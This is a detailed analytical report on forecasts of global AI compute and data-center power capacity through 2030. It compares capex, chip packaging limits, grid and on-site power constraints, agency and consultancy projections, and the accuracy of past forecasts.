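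But capex can't keep growing at 70 percent a year until 2030. At that rate, the four companies would spend about $6 trillion in 2030, three times their operating cash flow even if cash flow grew 30 percent a year. Lenders would have to provide about $4 trillion that year. Spending growth will have to slow towards the growth rate of cash flow well before then, even if demand doesn't fall.

If capex grew 30 percent a year after 2027 and chips became 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the amount of compute added annually would grow about 1.7-fold each year. Starting from additions of 40 to 65 million H100e in 2027, cumulative sales would reach about 470 to 730 million H100e by the end of 2030. If capex grew 40 percent a year, as Amazon's hopes for its cloud business might justify, the range would be 540 to 840 million. Both ranges are below the 1 billion H100e that packaging could support,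 so the higher forecasts for 2030 require AI revenue to grow faster than these rates, or investors to cover a much larger share of the cost.

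## Can power supply and data-center construction keep pace with the chips?

Power shortages and slow construction are delaying individual AI data centers, but in late 2026 chip supply is probably still the tighter limit on the global total. By 2030, countries could plausibly add enough power to run about 0.5 to 1.2 billion H100e. TSMC's packaging plans allow for about 1 billion, so power could become the tighter limit if chips' energy efficiency improves slowly or many on-site power plants fail to get permits.

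### From gigawatts to H100e

Analysts turn a power forecast into a compute forecast by estimating how much power reliably reaches the data center, subtracting cooling and other building overhead, and dividing the rest by the watts each H100e needs.

Power plants can't supply their full rated capacity to customers. PJM, the largest US grid, plans for about 20 percent more capacity than it expects to need and counts on turbines for only 90 percent of their rating, according to Patel. One gigawatt of power plants therefore supports about 0.75 GW of data centers (0.9 ÷ 1.2). On-site plants also need spare generators. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that hyperscaler sites need about 1.2 times their IT power and other sites 1.4 times. The table applies these ratios to Nvidia's GB200 servers, which need 826 watts of IT power per H100e.

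| One gigawatt of | IT power it supports | Compute with GB200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 0.54–0.63 GW | 0.65–0.76 million H100e |
| Site power | 0.71–0.83 GW | 0.86–1.0 million H100e |
| IT power | 1 GW | 1.2 million H100e |

More efficient chips provide more compute per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives estimates for the US sites of Stargate, a data-center project by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, should hold Nvidia Blackwell chips equivalent to 1.0 million H100s. A 2 GW site in neighboring Shackelford County, due in late 2028, should hold the equivalent of 4.2 million, which is 2.5 times as much compute per gigawatt. The Abilene estimate uses a disclosed number of chips, while the Shackelford estimate assumes that energy efficiency keeps improving at its past rate.

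Data on the largest sites support that assumption so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven. These rates equal 2.3x and 3.3x a year, so compute per watt has grown about 1.4x a year.

The long-run rate of improvement in chips' energy efficiency is less certain. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, cites estimates of 26 percent a year for a broad set of GPUs from 2010 to 2023 and 40 percent for nine widely used AI chips since 2019. Its 52 percent scenario adds the gain from training models with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, so it doesn't apply to H100e, which already measures 8-bit speed. At 26 to 40 percent a year, the average gigawatt of site power would run 2.1 to 3.6 million H100e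 at the end of 2030, up from about 0.67 million at the end of 2025.

### The Epoch AI and EPRI forecast

The white paper projects that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 10 GW in 2025 to over 100 GW in 2030, and those in the United States from 5 GW to over 50 GW. It compares four methods:

| Basis of the projection | Annual growth | World in 2030 | United States in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
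| Installed Nvidia computing power, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Rapid growth in chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Hyperscaler capex keeps growing as in 2025 | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's capex forecast | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

In the two capex rows, the growth rate applies to spending, and so to the gigawatts added each year. EPRI assumes that a dollar will keep buying about the same amount of power capacity, because chips improve at similar rates per watt and per dollar. The 100 GW result looks like an error. The paper describes it as 10 GW of existing capacity plus 14 GW added in 2025, with additions growing 40 percent a year through 2029, which comes to about 163 GW.

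The starting point also looks low now, since Epoch AI later estimated about 30 GW at the end of 2025. At 64 percent growth a year, that would reach about 360 GW at the end of 2030, three times the paper's figure.

The paper also assumes the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, although it cites data that put the US share of large AI clusters at 75 percent. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) projects that US AI data centers will reach up to 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue.

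For a single large training run, EPRI projects 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, up from about 0.1 GW in early 2025. The formula is:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in training time)

If compute per training run grows 4.2x a year, efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year, and runs get 10 to 20 percent longer each year, the power needed per run grows 2.2x to 2.9x a year. Runs have been lengthening faster than the assumed rate, which held down the power they needed. But a run longer than 14 or 15 months would lose out to one started later with better chips and algorithms.

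A 16 GW training run would need more than twice the capacity of the largest US power plant. Developers could spread it over several sites, as Google has done with its Gemini models. The paper does not model whether utilities can supply this much power, so its figures are forecasts of demand.

### How much announced capacity gets built?

Announced capacity is a poor guide to how much will open in the near term. Sightline Climate (2026), a market intelligence firm, counted 190 GW of large data centers announced since 2024, at 777 sites. At least 16 GW was due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction in March, and building usually takes 12 to 18 months. In 2025, 26 percent of expected capacity was late. Latitude Media (2026) reports that Sightline expected delays at 30 to 50 percent of the large data centers due in 2026, and that developers had not disclosed how a quarter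 of the projects would get power.

CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) gives a similar outlook for 2027, with 6.3 GW under construction out of 21.5 GW announced. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the same 2026 estimates to another firm, Currence, in July. Currence's figures also cover 777 projects and 190 GW, so they are not independent confirmation.

SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, disputes this whole account. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline's data consist largely of speculative projects that were never likely to open in 2026. They find that the top two hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its year-end forecast for North America by about 1 percent for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves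 and by less than 5 percent for those they lease. However, the firm sells a competing dataset, and the stability of its forecast does not show that the forecast is accurate.

Chip sales suggest that SemiAnalysis is closer to the truth. The 13 million H100e sold in 2025 would need at least 15 GW of data centers, even if every chip were as efficient as Nvidia's B200. Sightline counted only about 6 GW of new capacity that year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Some of the remaining chips were waiting for installation or went into older and smaller sites, but Sightline's database still misses too much of the new capacity to show what share of the total is late.

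A single capacity figure for Stargate can be misleading. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that the seven US sites would exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating, all of it in Abilene. Epoch AI had first estimated the operating capacity at 0.6 GW and corrected it after a post by Oracle. By November, Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.15 GW including cooling, close to the planned 1.2 GW. Developments Today's *OpenAI is framing compute as the central infrastructure problem* reports that OpenAI has announced passing its goal of 10 GW in the United States. This refers to capacity OpenAI has secured, most of which isn't running yet.

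The table compares plans listed in the white paper with Epoch AI's estimates from 15 months later. The plans give peak power for the whole site, while the newer figures cover IT power only.

| Site | Plan as of August 2025 | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Abilene | 1.2 GW in 2026 | 0.82 GW running |
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 0.45 GW in 2025, later 2.2 GW | 1.04 GW running, 1.9 GW planned for 2028 |
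| xAI, Colossus 2, Memphis | Over 1 GW, no date | 0.95 GW running, 1.5 GW planned for 2027 |
| Meta, Hyperion, Louisiana | 1.5 GW by end of 2027, 2 GW by 2030 | 1.6 GW planned for 2028 |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin | 1.5 GW in 2027 | 2.3 GW planned for 2028 |

These projects have mostly stayed close to schedule. Microsoft's full build-out in Wisconsin has moved from 2027 to 2028, but the site has also grown. Meta's Louisiana site is ahead of its earlier plan, which was to reach 2 GW by 2030. The 1.6 GW of IT power corresponds to about 2 GW of total site power. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

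### Where projects get stuck

The grid operator PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. New power plants can't close the gap quickly because they have to wait for a grid connection. The median wait in the US was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months, Works in Progress reports. By contrast, a gigawatt-scale data center can take two years or less to build (Epoch AI, 2025).

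Speculative requests inflate the queues for grid connections. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing over 410 GW of requests from large customers, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues call 311 GW of this "phantom" demand. A Texas law now requires applicants to show that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, which has slowed speculative filings.

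**Gas turbines.** Only three companies make the large, efficient combined-cycle turbines, and buyers wait years for them. Google has been paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Patel. Elon Musk told the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, that the wait for one turbine's blades extended beyond 2030. Smaller turbines can come online much faster. Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky.

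**Transformers and other equipment.** A Bloomberg article in April 2026 linked delays to US dependence on Chinese electrical parts. At the sites that Knuhtsen and colleagues examined, equipment problems caused months of delay. The cloud company Nebius expected its developer to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site in four months, but delivery took 10 or 11. Suppliers delivered late, and then installing the power and cooling equipment took far longer than putting up the building. An exploding transformer may have added to delays at a site in Denton, Texas.

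The Abilene data center needed about 5,000 workers at the peak of construction. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take over 400,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He thinks builders will cope by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers with their wiring and cooling already installed.

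**Permits and local opposition** can delay even a well-funded project, such as Stargate's New Mexico site. Oracle and its developer planned to power the campus off-grid with two gas plants, each designed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger stricter regulation. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,000 public comments and an order for a hearing, the companies switched to fuel cells, which pollute far less.

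The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let it cross public land, and in May 2026 federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, but Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) reports that Oracle warned its partners in September that power might be late but kept its start date.

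Opposition to data centers has grown since the spring, when at least 12 states had bills to pause construction, but the bans in force covered places where almost no data centers were planned. 정 reports that by October 2026, developers had delayed, withdrawn or failed to win approval for at least 47 large US projects that year. After the November elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is as much as all the capacity in Sightline's worldwide database, so it must include many projects at a very early stage.

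### Is power a tighter limit than chips?

Patel thinks power will be hard to get but will not be the main limit this decade. More than 16 manufacturers sell gas-powered generating equipment, including ship engines, converted aircraft engines and fuel cells, and they have data-center orders totaling hundreds of gigawatts. He expects on-site generation to provide about half of new capacity by the end of the decade. According to Patrizio, it already accounts for nearly half of announced capacity, counting sites that combine it with grid power.

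AI companies can afford to generate power on site. Patel estimates that this could cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant. A data center with 1 GW of IT power needs 1.6 to 1.9 GW of generating capacity, so the extra cost could be $3 to $4 billion on a facility that costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

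Others expect power to set the limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. The chief executive of PJM, a grid operator, has said, "We need capacity – a lot of capacity." MISO, which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana, has warned that the risk of shortages will grow unless companies build more power plants. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that grid, permitting and political constraints are tightening, though US projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

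Rising prices are some evidence that electricity is getting scarcer. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Ostrovsky notes that some observers blame PJM's forecasts instead. Since 2024, EPRI has raised its projection of data centers' electricity use in 2030 by about 60 percent, to between 9 and 17 percent of the US total (Blanford, in *Powering Intelligence*).

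As Patel says, money can buy generators, but it can't secure a pipeline route or an air permit as easily. Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but brings those risks. For now, chips look scarcer than powered data-center space. Memory makers have sold out years ahead, which would be unlikely if buyers had nowhere to run the chips.

The grid is the harder problem for 2030. A power plant that joins the grid-connection queue now will connect in mid-2031 if it waits the median 55 months. So most of the additional power that doesn't come from plants already in the queue must come from on-site generation or spare grid capacity.

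Grids have spare capacity because utilities size them for the hottest days of the year. According to Ostrovsky, the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent. Patel suggests that batteries and backup plants could free up 200 GW, but admits that the regulation would be difficult.

If the United States gets the 76 GW and an equal amount from on-site plants, it would add about 150 GW. If that is 50 to 75 percent of the world's new AI capacity, the world would add 200 to 300 GW, for a total of 230 to 330 GW. That could run 0.5 to 1.2 billion H100e, at 2.1 to 3.6 million per gigawatt. Plants already in the queue could raise the total, but agreements for data centers to shut down at peak times are still at an early stage. The 1 billion H100e that packaging allows would need 280 to 470 GW, so on these assumptions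 there would be enough power only if efficiency gains stayed near the top of their historical range.

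## What do energy agencies, consultancies and banks forecast, and why do they disagree?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030. McKinsey and Structure Research expect AI data centers to have a capacity of about 150 GW by then, half the 300 GW that the AI Futures Project forecasts. The different units explain only some of the disagreement. The IEA's figures imply at most about 85 GW of AI capacity in 2030, and the industry may have bought enough chips to fill that by the end of 2027.

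### How the IEA builds its forecast

The IEA estimates how many servers the world has and how much electricity they use. According to the IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), its modelers work in three steps:

1. **Equipment:** They take the installed stock from IDC, a market research firm, and project its growth from shipments, mainly of servers.
2. **Use:** They estimate how hard the equipment works, using scientific papers and outside data.
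3. **Overhead:** They add cooling and other building equipment.

In simplified form:

electricity in a year (TWh) = IT capacity (GW) × average use × overhead ratio × 8.76

The International Institute of Refrigeration's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres* gives the IEA's average overhead ratio as 1.41. At that ratio, one gigawatt of servers that draws 60 percent of its capacity on average uses about 7.4 TWh a year, including overhead (1 GW × 0.60 × 1.41 × 8,760 hours).

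Shipment forecasts are a good guide for the next few years because they reflect what factories can make and what buyers have ordered. They are much less useful for 2030, so forecasts for later years depend on judgments about AI adoption and supply. Even past electricity use is uncertain. The IEA estimated that data centers used between 0.9 and 1.3 percent of the world's electricity in 2022.

### From 945 to 1,000 TWh

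In April 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected in its base case that data centers would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. That is an average draw of 108 GW. The projection covers all data centers, including those that run websites and company databases.

The growth rates allow a rough estimate of AI's electricity use. In the base case, electricity use by accelerated servers, the kind that hold AI chips, grows 30 percent a year, or 4.8-fold in six years, and accounts for almost half of the total increase of 530 TWh. Together, these figures imply that accelerated servers used about 65 TWh in 2024 and will use about 315 TWh in 2030. Applying the 1.41 ratio for overhead raises the 2030 figure to about 440 TWh, an average draw of 51 GW. At 60 percent average utilization, that would require 85 GW of capacity.

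The IEA also modeled three alternatives. The figures below are for 2035, so they don't give a range for the 2030 forecast.

| Case | Main assumption | All data centers in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, with fewer supply and siting problems | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base case | Main expectation | Nearly 1,200 TWh (implied) |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, with more efficient hardware and software | About 970 TWh |
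| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains | About 700 TWh |

A year later, the forecast had hardly changed. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, projects that data centers' electricity use will grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Use by AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, which would bring it to 4.5 times the 2024 level. The earlier forecast was that it would more than quadruple by 2030, according to *IEA Report*, a summary by ERRA, an association of energy regulators.

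Tripling in five years requires growth of about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA expects this slowdown because electricity, grid connections, chips and capital are scarce. It thinks these bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that growth could be stronger after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

The newest figure, 1,000 TWh, comes from the IEA's World Energy Outlook, published on 19 November 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes it to the Stated Policies Scenario. This scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force (Evans, *IEA*, Carbon Brief, 2026). The figure therefore assumes those policies, and the IEA also publishes other scenarios.

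The IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60 percent of the electricity for US data centers in 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). The shortage of gas turbines therefore matters to the IEA's forecast too.

The IEA's forecast total for 2030 has risen only about 6 percent since April 2025, while the outlook for chips has changed a lot. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75 percent more in 2026. TSMC and ASML have raised their expansion plans since the April 2026 update.

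### What consultancies and banks expect

McKinsey, a management consultancy, forecasts how much data-center capacity customers will want. Its 2025 paper *The cost of compute* projected that this demand would almost triple by 2030, with AI accounting for about 70 percent of it. Meeting the demand would take $6.7 trillion of investment, including $5.2 trillion for AI.

| McKinsey scenario | AI capacity added, 2025–2030 | Investment in AI capacity | Cost per gigawatt |
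|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |
| Middle scenario | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| Constrained demand | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |

McKinsey's middle scenario ends with 156 GW of AI capacity, which implies a starting point of 31 GW. The main uncertainty is how much value businesses get from AI. McKinsey expects gains in model efficiency to make little difference to total demand, because developers would use the savings for more training and experiments.

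Spending is already on course for McKinsey's middle scenario. If the nine companies that TrendForce tracks put three-quarters or slightly more of their capex into AI, they will spend about $1.9 to $2.3 trillion on it from 2025 through 2027. Reaching the scenario's total would then take around $1 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, about the same as in 2027. The total also includes power plants and transmission lines, which utilities often pay for, so the technology companies could cut their spending after 2027 and the world would still reach it.

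Bain (2025), another consultancy, bases its forecast on AI models' demand for computing, which it finds has grown at more than twice the rate of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. If demand doubles every year while chips improve at the pace of Moore's law, power use has to grow about 1.4x a year to make up the difference. Bain concludes that global compute could require 200 GW by 2030, half of it in the United States. It isn't clear whether the 200 GW includes non-AI computing.

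Bain estimated that the buildout would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year, and that cloud companies would need $2 trillion of annual revenue to sustain it. Revenue would fall $800 billion short even if customers moved all their in-house computing to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI. Bain's spending estimate is already out of date. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, although some of that goes to warehouses and other assets.

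Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (July 2026) projects that AI data-center capacity will grow 66-fold, from 2.3 GW to 150 GW by 2030. The firm, which studies the data-center industry, adds up company plans. It tracks 14 large companies and 38 smaller cloud providers and government-backed projects, and checks that the capacity they own matches the capacity customers use.

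The 2.3 GW must leave out some of the world's AI capacity. OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and by November 2026 the sites in Abilene, New Carlisle and Memphis had a combined 2.8 GW of IT power. The firm may be counting only one type of facility. The 66-fold growth therefore can't be applied to the world's stock, and if the 150 GW is based on the same narrow definition, the full total would be higher.

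Banks tend to forecast spending. Morgan Stanley expects $1.2 trillion of cloud capex in 2027, which would pay for about 18 GW of AI capacity.

### Converting terawatt-hours to gigawatts

The IEA's forecast is closer to the consultancies' than it looks, because the IEA's 108 GW is average power draw while the consultancies forecast capacity. McKinsey's 156 GW for AI implies about 220 GW for all data centers, and Bain forecasts 200 GW. The IEA's figure is 49 percent of McKinsey's implied total and 54 percent of Bain's. All three forecasts could be right if data centers draw about half of their capacity on average, which is plausible because operators fill new buildings gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first.

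The 300 GW forecast is much harder to reconcile with the IEA's. At 60 percent average utilization, 300 GW of AI capacity would use about 1,580 TWh of electricity a year. That is two-thirds more than the 945 TWh the IEA projected for all data centers, and about 3.6 times the 440 TWh that its growth rates imply for AI.

A total of 1,580 TWh would still be less than 5 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. The IEA forecasts that world consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Going from 30 to 300 GW of AI capacity would account for about a quarter of that increase. In the IEA's April 2026 projection, all data centers account for 9 percent of it.

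Timing explains part of the gap. The IEA's figure covers electricity used throughout 2030, while 300 GW is a total for the end of the year and may include some chips that aren't installed yet. The table applies these corrections one after another, assuming capacity grows 1.46x in 2030.

| Assumption | AI electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 300 GW all year, at 60% use | 1,580 TWh |
| Average capacity during the year, about 250 GW | 1,310 TWh |
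| One-quarter delay before chips run | 1,200 TWh |
| 40% use instead of 60% | 800 TWh |
| Implied by the IEA's April 2025 growth rates | 440 TWh |

The 60 percent figure is an assumption. It accounts for chips sitting idle some of the time and for busy servers usually drawing less than their nameplate power, the maximum that engineers plan for. Even at 40 percent, an assumption generous to the IEA's forecast, AI would use almost twice as much electricity as the forecast implies.

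With the timing corrections, average use would have to fall to about 22 percent to close the gap. Companies are unlikely to pay over $40 billion for a gigawatt of hardware and use so little of it. Longer delays can't plausibly close the gap either. If growth runs at 2.2x in 2026 and 1.46x a year after that, the AI Futures Project's total passes 85 GW around September 2027. The IEA's implied 85 GW is an average for 2030, so new chips would have to sit unused for almost three years.

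The two forecasts must therefore assume very different numbers of AI servers. If AI's electricity use only triples between 2025 and 2030, chip sales will have fallen well short of what the AI Futures Project expects, because running 300 GW of AI capacity in 2030 would take far more electricity than that.

### Is the IEA's forecast too low?

The two sides give similar estimates of current power use. If accelerated servers' electricity use grew 50 percent in 2025, as it did at AI-focused data centers, it reached about 98 TWh, or 138 TWh with overhead, which is an average draw of 16 GW. The 30 GW of AI data center capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025 would draw 18 GW at 60 percent utilization.

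The forecasters disagree about growth, and chip sales in 2026 already support the higher forecasts. If companies sell 33 million H100e in 2026, the chips will need about 27 GW of IT power, or at least 33 GW with overhead. That would raise the total from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 63 GW. Adding the 18 GW implied by Morgan Stanley's spending forecast would bring it to about 81 GW by the end of 2027, close to what the IEA's figures imply for 2030. For the IEA's figures to hold, AI capacity would then have to stay almost flat for three years. At 40 percent use, the IEA's figures would allow about 125 GW, but growth would still have to slow sharply.

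The IEA's own satellite data also show faster growth. The capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, which is over 2x a year. Electricity use lags behind capacity while operators fill new sites, so some of this growth is probably missing from the 2025 consumption figures.

The IEA's work on power supply, however, gives reason to doubt 300 GW. The agency expects on-site gas plants to supply only 15 to 27 GW of data-center power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of such US projects, and reliable supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses.

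The estimate that countries could add enough power for 230 to 330 GW of AI capacity assumed 76 GW from on-site plants in the United States. Replacing that figure with the IEA's 15 to 27 GW lowers the world total to about 150 to 235 GW. New power plants already waiting for grid connections could raise that total.

The table converts the forecasts to H100e, assuming that the average gigawatt of site power runs 2.1 to 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2030. The IEA row uses the 85 GW calculated above.

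| Forecast | AI capacity in 2030 | Electricity at 60% use | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA (implied) | 85 GW | 440 TWh | 0.2–0.3 billion H100e |
| Structure Research | 150 GW | 790 TWh | 0.3–0.5 billion H100e |
| McKinsey, middle scenario | 156 GW | 820 TWh | 0.3–0.6 billion H100e |
| AI Futures Project | 300 GW | 1,580 TWh | 0.6–1.1 billion H100e |

If capex grows 30 to 40 percent a year after 2027, it would buy a total of about 500 to 800 million H100e by the end of 2030. McKinsey's middle scenario reaches the bottom of that range if chips keep getting more efficient at the recent rate. The IEA's implied figure is well below the range.

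### What the forecasters sell

McKinsey and Bain advise companies that build, supply and use data centers. Forecasting a huge investment race makes that advice look more valuable, and McKinsey tells executives that current investment lags demand. But both firms also warn about building too much, and their 2025 spending estimates now look low. Structure Research sells the full version of its report and runs an industry conference, so a dramatic growth figure is useful publicity. Banks earn fees for arranging the debt that increasingly pays for data centers, which gives them an incentive to forecast that the boom will continue.

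The IEA doesn't profit from a high forecast, but its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* lists peer reviewers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the turbine maker GE Vernova. These companies would mostly benefit if governments planned for more data centers, so their influence is unlikely to explain a low forecast.

The IEA's responsibilities are a more likely reason for the disagreement. Governments use its scenarios to plan power plants and grids that last for decades, and customers could end up paying for any that aren't needed. The agency therefore has good reason to discount data centers that developers have announced but may never build. It makes less sense to discount AI chips that companies have already bought.

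## How accurate were the forecasts made between 2022 and 2025?

Most of these forecasts were too low. Actual chip revenue and capital spending were usually 1.3 to 1.8 times what had been forecast one to two years earlier, and at least three times the forecast in two cases from mid-2023. Dean's forecast of the compute stock was within about 10 percent of the amount sold, but it was made only nine months ahead. This record suggests that current spending forecasts for 2027 may also be low. It is much weaker evidence about 2030, because nearly all the forecasts covered the same boom.

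### The scorecard

The ratio in the table is the outcome divided by the prediction, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. "Analysts" means the average of Wall Street analysts' estimates. RAND is a US research organization. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so its fiscal 2026 is roughly calendar 2025. Outcomes marked with an asterisk are projections for years that haven't ended.

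| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar | May 2023 | Nvidia data-center revenue of $30bn in fiscal 2025 | $115bn | 3.8 |
| AMD | June 2023 | Accelerator sales of $68bn in 2025 (implied) | $200bn | 3.0 |
| AMD | Dec 2023 | Accelerator sales of $130bn in 2025 (implied) | $200bn | 1.5 |
| Analysts | Jan 2024 | Nvidia data-center revenue of $21.6bn in the quarter to April 2025 | $39.1bn | 1.8 |
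| Analysts | Early 2024 | Hyperscaler capex up 20% in 2024 | Up 56% | 1.3 |
| IEA | Early 2024 | AI data centers use 90 TWh in 2026 | About 138 TWh already in 2025 | Over 1.5 |
| SemiAnalysis | Mar 2024 | 40 GW of AI IT power in 2026 (stock) | 40 GW running, 50 GW sold* | 1.0–1.3 |
| Analysts | May 2024 | Nvidia data-center revenue of $144bn in fiscal 2026 | $194bn | 1.3 |
| TSMC | 2024 | Packaging capacity up 1.6x in 2025 | Up almost 1.9x | 1.2 |
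| Analysts | Early 2025 | Hyperscaler capex up 20% in 2025 | Up 73% | 1.4 |
| RAND | 2025 | 21 GW of AI data centers in 2025 (stock) | About 30 GW | 1.4 |
| Dean | Apr 2025 | 18 million H100e at end of 2025 (stock) | 20 million sold, 16 million running | 1.1 or 0.9 |
| Dean | Apr 2025 | 15 GW of AI data centers at end of 2025 (stock) | About 30 GW | 2.0 |
| Dean | Apr 2025 | Packaging capacity doubles in 2025 | Up almost 1.9x | 0.9 |
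| Analysts | Sept 2025 | Nvidia data-center revenue of $254bn in fiscal 2027 | $393bn* | 1.5 |
| S&P Global | Oct 2025 | AI infrastructure revenue above $250bn in 2025 | $337bn, on a wider definition | Up to 1.3 |
| Analysts | Dec 2025 | Hyperscaler capex of $527bn in 2026 | $777bn* | 1.5 |

The RAND figure comes from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which also cites RAND forecasts of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. Chip sales in 2026 would bring the total to about 63 GW by the end of the year, so the 2027 forecast also looks low.

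### AMD's estimates of the chip market

AMD, the second-largest seller of general-purpose AI GPUs, has repeatedly raised its estimate of annual accelerator sales:

- In June 2023, its chief executive, Lisa Su, expected the market to grow from about $30 billion that year to over $150 billion in 2027, as Data Center Dynamics reported.
- In December 2023, AMD raised the 2023 figure to $45 billion, according to Reuters' *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year* (2023). It raised the 2027 figure to $400 billion (Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*).
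- In June 2025, Su expected sales to exceed an earlier estimate of $500 billion for 2028, Fortune (2025) reported.
- In July 2026, Su put the market at $200 billion in 2025 and $1.4 trillion in 2030 (GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030*).
- In September 2026, AMD raised the 2030 figure again, to $2 trillion, according to SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion*.

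A November 2025 forecast of over $1 trillion for 2030 also covered ordinary processors and networking, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share*, so it doesn't belong in this series.

AMD's first miss came partly from an estimate for 2023 that was too low. AMD raised that estimate by half within six months, and Nvidia alone took in $47.5 billion from data centers in a fiscal year that nearly matched 2023, according to YCharts' *NVIDIA Corp (NVDA)*. The threefold miss for 2025 is the product of a starting point that was 1.5 times too low and growth that was about twice as fast as AMD expected.

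AMD's forecasts were too low, even though the company benefits from making its market look large. Su said in November 2025 that many people had called the later estimates "too high" (The Next Platform, 2025). She also recalled that AMD had started at $300 billion, but its June 2023 forecast was half that.

### Forecasts of Nvidia's revenue

In May 2023, Nvidia predicted revenue of $11 billion for the next quarter, over 50 percent more than analysts expected (Gordon 2023, *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise*). In response, Morningstar's *Nvidia Stock at a Glance* projected that annual data-center revenue would double from $15 billion by fiscal 2025, two years earlier than in its previous forecast. It predicted that sales would jump once and then stay near the new level for the rest of the year. Instead, data-center revenue more than tripled in fiscal 2024 and more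 than doubled again the year after.

Later forecasts were more accurate. The table shows how far off the consensus was at different times before the end of the fiscal year, using estimates collected by Visible Alpha, a data service owned by S&P Global.

| Date of consensus | Fiscal year | Months to year-end | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 2025 | 8 | $105bn | $115bn | 1.10 |
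| May 2024 | 2026 | 20 | $144bn | $194bn | 1.35 |
| Sept 2025 | 2027 | 16 | $254bn | $393bn* | 1.55 |
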